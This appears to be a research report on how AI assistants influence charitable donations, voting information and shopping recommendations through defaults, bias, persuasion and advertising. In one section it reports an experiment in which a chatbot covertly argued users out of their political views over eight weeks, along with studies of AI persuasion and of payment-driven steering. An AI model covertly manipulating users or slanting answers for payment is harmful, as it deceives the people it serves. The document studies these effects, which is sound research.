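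*FairFund-Bench* (2026), the research closest to an audit of charity recommendations, tested how 14 models divided aid among individual claimants. The models favored minorities when rating one person at a time but penalized some groups when ranking people side by side. Charity recommendations could also change with the format, so an audit would need to test several formats and include questions that mention a faith, a town or a cause.

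### How many donors ask an assistant

Few donors say that AI affects where they give. The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* covers a survey from the end of 2025. In that survey, 59% of Americans said they usually look for information or ask questions before giving, but 7% of donors said AI summaries had influenced their choices. People may not notice such an influence, and more of them use assistants now.

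*How will AI tools affect online giving?* (Uchida, 2025) describes a report by the agency Blue State, which found that donors increasingly use AI to search for nonprofits. Donors who reach a charity's site from a chatbot are less likely to give right away, but their average gift is $250, according to figures from the same report on the website Nonprofit Tech for Good. A charity that counts only same-day gifts would therefore miss some of the money that assistants bring in.

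A trusted recommender can direct large sums. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49% more than the year before, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. It attributes the growth largely to returning donors, so the increase is not evidence that assistants are sending it many new donors.

### Advice that leaves donations unchanged

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice from an assistant changes how much people give. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers registered their plan in advance and paid out the money as the winners had decided.

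People who talked to ChatGPT gave an average of £25.8, compared with £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this does not show that ChatGPT's advice had no effect. The reported statistics are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1, so a large increase is unlikely.

Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also affirmed what participants planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This frequent agreement may be why it changed so little.

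When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would split the prize itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount to a user, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. This difference is a good reason not to treat the May test as a record of what donors hear, since an assistant that would give its own hypothetical money to a malaria charity may still tell a user that the local animal shelter is a fine choice.

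### Persuasion that raises money

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate to Save the Children by giving them concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In text chats, it competed against 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. Afterwards, each potential donor chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

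The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the paper reported that Claude's effect was nearly three times as large. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 to divide and could no longer detect an effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

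These results do not contradict the lottery experiment, because Claude had instructions to raise money, while ChatGPT had instructions only to advise people on their own decision and stay on topic. But the experiments also differed in other ways. People may part with pennies more easily than with a £97 prize, and the people who talked to Claude did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. To find out how much the instructions matter, researchers would have to test one model with each set of instructions and keep everything else the same.

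Ordinary assistants are closer to the adviser, but an operator, including a charity, can turn one into a persuader by changing its system prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones. The gain from AI-written appeals alone may be modest. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and several charities, and AI-written social media posts raised only slightly more than posts written by people.

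### Moving money from one charity to another

Both the lottery and the fundraising experiment offered a single charity, so they measured how much people gave. An assistant's default mainly affects which charity gets the money, which neither experiment tested.

White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked about 1,950 Americans to divide $1 between their favorite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalized conversation in which a model argued for the malaria charity increased that charity's share by 46.6% relative to a control conversation, and a fixed message written by a model increased it by 28.7%. A later version, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, reports a 45.9% increase from the conversation. These increases are relative, so if the control group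 gave the malaria charity 40 cents (an invented figure), a 46% increase would raise that to about 58 cents.

A model can also argue successfully for other causes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked with participants to promote one of eight British campaigns, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants then chose whether a donation should go to the campaign's organization or to another charity. The conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to choose the campaign's organization in one experiment and 6.1 points in another. The effects on behavior were concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

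An assistant may shift money between charities without being told to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide a donation budget among three charities, some with help from a Gemini model that summarized or asked questions. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less than in groups without help when the model summarized, and 5.5 points less when it followed a set of principles for good discussion.

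The researchers suspect from the transcripts that the model gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it shows how a neutral instruction can have uneven effects. The groups preferred the model's help, although it did not significantly improve their agreement.

### Good advice, bias or a moral view

Suppose someone asks where to give $100, says nothing else, and the assistant recommends the Against Malaria Foundation. There is a good case for this answer, because the person wants to help, charities differ greatly in how much they achieve per dollar, and donors cannot see that difference by comparing websites. An assistant that passes on an evaluator's findings gives donors information they would probably want.

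A donor who wants to help must still decide whom to help. When a commenter on the May test asked Claude about Jewish giving, Claude described a traditional order that starts with family in need and moves on to the poor of one's own city, the wider Jewish community and then humanity. It added that communities survive through mutual obligation. A donor who puts neighbors first for these reasons is not mistaken about the price of mosquito nets, so better data on nets would not change their mind.

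White and colleagues' experiment supports the case for cost-effectiveness less than it seems to. People moved money to the malaria charity after hearing the evidence, which suggests that some of them lacked information. But models also moved people toward eight quite different campaigns, so a successful argument does not show that a cause fits the donor's values. The evidence would be more convincing if donors kept their new choice after hearing an equally skilled argument for their local charity.

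The organization Giving Compass, by contrast, has a platform meant to direct donors to smaller nonprofits. In *Using AI to Redirect Donor Support to Smaller Organizations*, Alegria and Barnett (2026) gave 291 American donors $50 to donate to a nonprofit that was new to them. They randomly assigned some to use the platform and others to use general internet tools. The platform's users were more likely to give locally and chose nonprofits with smaller assets. Alegria and Barnett see this as more equitable giving, though an effective altruist might think it moves money away from the people it could help most.

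Comparing charities by cost-effectiveness also requires moral judgments. Evaluators have to decide how to weigh a prevented death against a year of schooling, and whether a hen's suffering counts. Seven of the ten answers in the May test left animals out. A small food bank may also do excellent work but be unable to pay for a study that would prove it, so a default that rewards strong evidence will favor charities whose results are easy to measure.

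Whether the malaria recommendation is good advice therefore depends on what the donor has already decided. If the donor wants to prevent as many deaths as possible, cost per death prevented is the right measure, and a charity that does well on it deserves the recommendation. If the donor wants to help their own town, or is paying zakat, the obligatory Muslim alms with rules about who may receive them, steering the money to a global health charity overrides their wishes and can fairly be called bias. If the donor hasn't decided anything, the recommendation rests on a contested but well-defended moral view.

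An assistant can state the goal behind its recommendation by introducing the charity as an option for someone who wants to save the most lives per dollar. A donor who cares more about their own town then knows to say so.

An assistant can also suggest dividing the gift. The Harvard Gazette (2023) describes research by Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene in which donors could split their money between a favorite charity and one that experts recommended. This increased support for effective giving by 76%. According to Caviola, splitting let donors feel effective without giving up the feelings that had moved them to give. The advantage for an assistant is that the donor picks one of the two charities, but someone still has to choose the experts who recommend the other.

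## Political and civic information and the problem of neutrality

With charities, an assistant can state the goal behind its recommendation and let the donor disagree. Politics is harder, because people also disagree about what counts as a fair answer. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll in which 15% of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

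Some voters already ask assistants whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate for mayor, in an open primary. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. She had given Claude a goal, so its answer was partly tactical advice. A voter who only asks which party fits their views leaves much more of the decision to the assistant.

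### Four meanings of neutrality

For an AI assistant, neutrality could mean giving each side equal space, giving each side space in proportion to its support, sticking to what is accurate whichever side benefits, or declining to recommend anyone.

Suppose a voter wants cheaper buses and stricter planning rules, and asks which of four parties fits those views. Parties A, B, C and D poll at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and D matches the voter best. The table shows what a 200-word answer might contain under each meaning.

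| Meaning of neutrality | What the voter reads | Space for party D |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50 words on each party | 50 words |
| Space in proportion to support | 100 words on A, 60 on B, 30 on C, 10 on D | 10 words |
| Accuracy | D fits best, with the policies that match | Most of the answer |
| Declining to recommend | No party, and a link to a voting aid | None |

Equal space helps small parties, but someone must decide which parties are large enough to include. Proportional space helps parties that are already large, and D can hardly win anyone over in ten words. Only the accurate answer addresses the voter's question, and it requires the assistant to know four party platforms and how much the voter cares about buses compared with planning.

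An assistant that declines to answer political questions leaves the person to other influences, such as campaign advertising, even if declining looks safest for the company. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that even inaction cannot be neutral, and that biased training data and human feedback create a technical obstacle in addition to the philosophical one. It also proposes ways to approximate neutrality.

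The best standard also depends on the question. A registration deadline has one correct answer, so accuracy is the only sensible standard. Giving each party equal space works well when a voter asks what the parties propose on housing. The standards conflict most when a voter asks which party best matches their views.

### Two parties in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four well-known chatbots as voting advisers before the general election of October 29, 2025. Its announcement of the results, *AP warns* (2025), compares them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online voting aids that match users with parties. According to Particle News, the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, and the authority tested them with simulated voters whose views matched the parties' positions.

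In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, a far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a green-left alliance. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. D66, the VVD, the SP and the PvdD came first much less often, and the BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never did. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), those last four rarely came first even when the voter's positions matched one of them perfectly.

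These results fail two of the four standards. If the same number of voters matched each of the 15 parties in parliament, an accurate adviser would have named the two favored parties in about 13% of cases. An adviser that followed the polls would have named them in just over a third of cases, based on the polling figure in Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*.

The authority said voters on either side were being "hoovered up" by one party. This resembles the popularity bias in shopping advice. According to Particle News, the authority attributed the skew to how the systems work and did not allege deliberate manipulation.

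Better retrieval may not be enough to remove political bias. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections with a method meant to separate the models' behavior from retrieval errors. It still found patterns that favored or disfavored particular parties, depending on the language and on what the model had learned in training.

However, voting aids are an imperfect standard of comparison. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on data from Smartvote, a Swiss voting aid, in which small choices about the questions, the weights and the measure of similarity substantially changed the recommendations. For example, a voter might answer three questions on a five-point scale. One party agrees exactly on two questions and is two points away on the third, while another is one point away on all three. If the voting aid adds up the gaps, the first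 party is the closer match, with a total of 2 rather than 3. If it squares the gaps before adding them, the second party is closer, with a total of 3 rather than 4. Both methods are reasonable, so some disagreement between a chatbot and StemWijzer would be acceptable. But any reasonable measure should include a party whose positions match the voter's exactly.

*Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) reports that Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, asked companies to prevent people from using their chatbots as voting guides. Most Americans in YouGov's survey took a similar view. Declining to give voting advice is a sound choice while the advice is this inaccurate, but the case for declining weakens if the advice improves.

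There is some evidence that AI can help people vote in line with their own views. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data from the website Ballotpedia, and others used their preferred source of election information. The guide's users chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. They also rated the guide as unbiased, although it is hard for people to judge bias when they can't see what an answer left out.

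### Voting rules before the US midterms

Most audits before the American midterms of November 3, 2026, focused on practical questions, such as how to register to vote. These questions have right answers, so auditors can count the errors.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 20 questions for each of ten states to six models in June, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions. The researchers judged 71% of the English answers to these accurate and complete, while 12% were outdated or wrong and most of the rest left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%.

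Many errors came from rules that had recently changed. When Arizona officials cannot match the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the earlier rule of five business days. In 2026, a voter who relied on that rule could have been two days late.

The other five questions for each state contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines. In English, the models refuted 91% of these claims and affirmed 1%. They did worse on vaguer worries that journalists had not already checked.

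Other audits produced very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

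| Audit | When | Answers with errors or outdated facts |
|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% for both |
| Forum AI, election questions | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% |

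The differences probably reflect the questions asked more than progress over time. States United asked routine questions about three states in its second round, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes and complicated rules. Accuracy also varied by chatbot in the October study, where Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. The researchers judged that 5.9% of all answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into going to vote on the wrong day.

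An assistant can also treat every party alike and still serve some voters better than others. Only 55% of the Spanish answers in the June audit were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points less than in English, mostly because they omitted details. If Spanish speakers miss more deadlines as a result, the assistant has affected the election.

When NPR pushed five chatbots for political advice, four listed candidates to vote for. Forum AI's study also looked at political advice, and biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right, according to News Times (2026).

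### Sending voters to official sources

A common remedy is to direct voters to the election office. In States United's second round, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers. The rate was 88.2% for answers about where to vote, which depends on the voter's address, but only 33.6% for the others.

Google's AI answers mentioned the state website 55.6% of the time until early February 2026, when Google began replacing many written election answers with bare lists of links. The rate then fell to zero because there was no text to recommend a website. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but nothing indicated which one came from the election office. By declining to answer, Google removed some useful advice as well as possible errors.

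It is less clear that citing official sources makes an answer more accurate. In the June audit, government websites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, but the model had probably not searched in those cases, so adding a link to the same answer would not have fixed it.

Experiments give better evidence on whether official information helps voters. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or a traditional digital guide in the weeks around the November 2024 election. The chatbot made people better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures. For the 2026 midterms in Montgomery County, Maryland, the University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project designed a three-group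 trial of a chatbot that uses official local sources.

These experiments put official information into the conversation instead of linking to it. A link helps only people who follow it, and few people click the sources in Google's AI summaries. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes doing both. By October 20, ChatGPT was giving American users information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with election officials, along with links for checking it. That seems better than a link alone, though it makes ChatGPT's accuracy depend on Democracy Works keeping up with every change in the rules.

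### Eight weeks of hidden argument

An assistant could get every deadline right and still slightly favor one side across many conversations without its users noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this fear with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

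Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such conversations.

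An earlier paper, Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), separates persuasion into two steps, since people must first receive a message and then accept it. Applied to the covert chatbot, this gives:

average effect = share of people who receive the argument × effect on those who do

An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone received the argument and moved by 1 point, or that one person in ten received it and moved by 10. Covert persuasion is weak in the first case. In the second, it is fairly strong but reaches few people, so its average effect could be much larger on a subject that people bring up every day.

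The gap between 1 and 21 points may also shrink with time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion contests, AI moved people's policy views by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but the shift had fallen to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. If the 21-point effect faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain.

Even so, this is the most direct evidence available on slow, hidden influence, and it should make people less worried about one form of it, a company secretly arguing its users out of opinions they already hold. It also fits with Tadepalli's (2026) argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, although slight influence spread over millions of conversations would be hard to see there.

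The experiment did not test the influence of ordinary defaults. It compared the covert chatbot with an unmodified one, so any slant they shared would cancel out. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade them, which suggests that ordinary defaults do have an influence.

People also had a view on the policy before the covert chatbot began to argue. A voter choosing among unknown school board candidates has no view to defend, and undecided voters were the ones who moved in the experiments on biased search results. Voters tend to have much more settled views on familiar candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that openly favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points toward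 her.

An assistant can also influence people by leaving things out. The Dutch chatbots could steer voters away from the CDA by not naming it, which would give those voters no argument to resist. We cannot infer the effect of years of such omissions from eight weeks of arguments about one policy.

Finally, a small effect on each person can matter in a close election. In an electorate of 10 million, if 15% of voters consult chatbots and 1% of those switch their vote in the same direction, 15,000 votes change. The experiment measured opinion on a policy, so this example illustrates scale and is not a forecast. It also assumes that the chatbots lean the same way, but Grok leaned differently from the others in Forum AI's study.

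### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some hidden political steering as deception. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. It rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The argument goes like this:

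1. AI companies market their products as tools that give the best and most reliable answer they can.
2. Customers therefore reasonably expect the company to aim for accuracy.
3. A company that steers answers toward an ideological goal without telling customers misleads them about something important.
4. That can be illegal deception, even if the company did it to comply with a state law.

A company could avoid the problem by disclosing its aims. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), the disclosure would have to be clear, prominent and strong enough to counter any contrary impression from its marketing. The law firm Steptoe calls the theory significant and new because it extends the concept of deception from what companies claim about a product to how they design the model.

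The best argument for the proposal is that users cannot protect themselves from steering they cannot see. The proposal could cover a product like the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment, if a company sold one. Requiring disclosure also leaves companies free to offer a conservative or progressive assistant, as long as they disclose its leaning.

It is unclear whether disclosure would weaken the steering. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning did not detectably weaken a model's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. Evidence may persuade people even when they know the motive behind it. If so, disclosure would mainly help them choose an assistant.

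In a joint comment, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF argues that the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of speech. It also says that the proposal exceeds the FTC's powers under Section 5, and that its vagueness would make it easier for officials to put informal pressure on AI companies.

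The objection about vagueness seems strongest for the questions that matter most here. An official can check a registration deadline against the law but has no similar way to check whether an answer gave a small party too little space. A company afraid of an investigation might then write answers to please whoever runs the FTC, which would itself create a political default.

State laws are also in dispute. The FTC says that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological goals, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict. EFF replies that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

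The proposal would also miss much of the problem that audits have found, because it covers only deliberate steering. If the Dutch chatbots favored two parties because of how they work, nobody had a hidden aim to disclose, but a voter matched with the wrong party would be just as badly served.

The July text is a nonbinding proposal. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until July 31, 2026, to help them write a final policy. The law firm BCLP points out that even a final policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue. But Section 5 already applies to AI products, so the FTC could bring a case without the statement and let a court decide whether hidden steering counts as deception.

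## Commercial incentives and advertising in assistants

Operators pay computing costs for every answer, but many of their users pay nothing. Operators can charge sellers instead, because sellers gain when an assistant names their products. Once sellers pay, the operator earns more from some recommendations than from others.

### When payment changes the advice

Suppose a runner asks an assistant for one pair of shoes. Shoe A is worth 10 to the runner, and its maker pays the operator 1 for the recommendation. Shoe B is worth 8, and its maker pays 4. As in the trade-off between pull and push, the operator weighs the user's value against the money. If payment has a weight of w relative to the user's value, the two scores are

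A: 10 + w

B: 8 + 4w

B wins when 3w is greater than 2, which means a weight above two thirds.

The threshold is the difference in user value divided by the difference in payment. If B were worth 9.9 instead of 8, a weight of just over 0.03 would be enough. Payment therefore affects the outcome of close calls first, and an assistant's default matters most in those cases.

Sergey Brin and Larry Page introduced Google in a 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and away from what consumers need. Google began selling search ads two years later.

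Bias can also add steps to a search. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien, 2011) showed that an intermediary can profit from making people search more than they would like. It loses some visitors who find this annoying but earns more from each one who stays. An assistant could similarly make the runner consider a paying brand before it mentions the best shoe.

Paying for recommendations can improve efficiency. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modeled firms that pay an adviser to recommend their products. A firm with lower costs can afford a larger commission, so commissions shift advice toward products that are cheaper to supply. Suppose a runner values shoe A at 10 and shoe B at 8, and A costs 7 to make while B costs 3. A creates a surplus of 3 and B a surplus of 5, so steering the runner to B is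 better for the economy as a whole. The runner is better off with B only if its price is more than 2 below A's.

In *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor found that the harm depends on how the favored seller makes money. If a seller earns more per customer by charging a higher price, being favored lets it raise its price, and customers lose. A news site funded by advertising earns more from readers who like it and stay longer, so being favored gives it a reason to improve, and its readers can end up better off than with unbiased advice. Sellers of running shoes look more like the first case, at least on price.

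### What restrains a paid adviser

An operator that recommends B too often may lose the runner altogether. Suppose the operator cares only about money, and a user who always gets A has a 2% chance of leaving after each question. That user asks 50 questions on average and brings in 50. If always recommending B raises the chance of leaving to 5%, the user asks 20 questions on average but brings in 80. At 10%, the user asks 10 and brings in 40. Since B pays four times as much per question, always recommending it earns more than always recommending A unless it makes users at least four times as likely to leave after each question.

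The risk of losing users' trust restrains the operator only if users can tell that the advice got worse. A runner who gets a decent shoe worth 8 has no reason to suspect that a shoe worth 10 existed. The experiment with Bing's reversed results suggests that even obvious faults may not drive many people away.

Competition helps when users can compare assistants, and asking two of them the same question takes a minute. But if the shortlists differ, the user still can't tell which assistant was influenced by payments. Users can also judge an assistant by how its past recommendations turned out, which works best for things they buy often. Someone who drinks bad coffee every morning will stop asking the assistant about coffee, but someone who buys a mattress every ten years may never learn that another one was better.

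These restraints are weakest when products are nearly equal. A user who gets a shoe worth 9.9 instead of 10 will not leave, so an operator that takes payment into account only in these cases loses almost nothing. The makers of the passed-over shoes bear most of the loss.

### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Harvard audience "I hate ads" and called them a "last resort", according to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. They first appeared in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

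More expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. The company also said it would keep ads away from users it believes are under 18 and from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

OpenAI's advertising business reportedly reached an annual revenue rate of about $100 million within six weeks, as Maier and colleagues note. By August 31 the rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). An annual rate projects the current pace over a year, so OpenAI had not yet collected that much. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year is at most about $1 per user, an eighth of the price of one month of Go. The average must be higher among people who see ads, since some users pay for ad-free plans and ads had only just reached many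 countries.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported on October 21 that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, and that ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a figure of 20,000 advertisers for late August. The October figure includes advertisers that have since stopped, so the two may not be comparable. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising-technology companies to fill unused ad space, so supply still seems to exceed demand.

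SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing tools, checked more than 50,000 commercial prompts across 20 subject areas. It found ChatGPT ads on 25.94% of them, compared with 29.45% in its earlier study of Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports August data in which 14.35% of ChatGPT's ads were unrelated to the prompt's topic. In a few categories, including "News & Politics", more than half were unrelated. Ads in that category may conflict with the promise to keep ads away from politics, though it could include harmless questions about newspaper subscriptions.

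### How an ad gets under an answer

The ad system works from the same conversation as the answer but runs separately, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). When a runner asks about shoes, it goes through these steps:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses both to find ads that might match.
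2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates from those ads.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance, the advertiser's targeting and budget, and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction, which the language model does not control, decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check drops an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

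The winning ad appears below the answer, under a neutral introduction that a different model writes. If the ad system fails, the answer appears anyway.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to keep first place. If a shoe shop bids $2 per click with a relevance of 0.9, and a car insurer bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2, the shop wins by 1.8 to 1.0. It pays $1.11 per click, because $1.11 × 0.9 is about 1.0, the insurer's score. The insurer could still win by bidding more than $9, so low relevance raises the bid an ad needs to win but doesn't exclude it.

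Advertisers can pay OpenAI each time a user sees an ad or each time a user clicks one. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI earns the same from a view whether or not the user cares about the ad, but when advertisers pay per click or purchase, it earns more if the user leaves the conversation ready to buy.

### Other companies' choices

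Google began putting ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier and colleagues. It draws these ads from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. The table lists the positions that Qiu and Mei found in companies' own documents in May 2026.

| Service | Paid ads | Other commercial features |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the free and Go plans | Purchases inside the chat |
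| Microsoft Copilot | Below answers, with an "ad voice" explaining how the ad relates to the conversation | Purchases inside the chat |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Draws on existing ad campaigns |
| Meta AI | None disclosed inside chats | Conversations may determine which ads people see elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | Purchases inside the service |
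| Claude | None, by stated policy | None listed |

An assistant can earn advertising money without displaying ads itself. For example, a user who tells Meta AI about a bad knee may later see an ad for a knee brace on Instagram. Meta can profit from the conversation even when the assistant's answer is sound.

In mid-January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, which is separate from its AI search (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In May, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid advertising in the app. "No current plans" commits Google to very little, and its reasons to reconsider have grown. Google's share price fell by more than 12% in one day in late October. Battelle, who writes about the search industry, attributes the fall to investors seeing Google's core business weaken as people move from search to AI answers.

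Anthropic has gone further than Google by saying that Claude will remain ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no unsolicited product placements. The policy, which was in force in May 2026, is also a selling point. Anthropic's Super Bowl ads drew more positive reactions than OpenAI's, according to the media-monitoring company Meltwater, cited in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

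Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business customers and refuses ads, so it earns nothing extra when Claude recommends one shoe over another. That removes one conflict of interest but not all of them. Betley and colleagues found that Claude judged Anthropic's prospects more favorably than OpenAI's. The refusal also doesn't bind a retailer that builds its own chatbot on Anthropic's model. Companies can also change their minds about advertising, as OpenAI did when it introduced its first ads 21 months after calling them a "last resort."

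### Commissions on purchases

An operator can also take a share of each sale. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. OpenAI said that merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases and that the fee would not influence product results. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. Buying in the chat saves the user some trouble, but it also earns OpenAI the fee, and an outsider could not tell which reason had more weight in the ranking.

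Commissions can create a bias even if every seller pays the same rate and nobody bids for better placement. At a hypothetical rate of 3%, an operator earns $2.40 from an $80 shoe and $4.80 from a $160 shoe. The operator therefore benefits from any habit that favors expensive products in the assistant's answers, such as starting with durability instead of price. A flat fee per purchase would remove this incentive, though the operator would still earn more from a purchase than from advice to keep the old shoes.

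### The argument for answer independence

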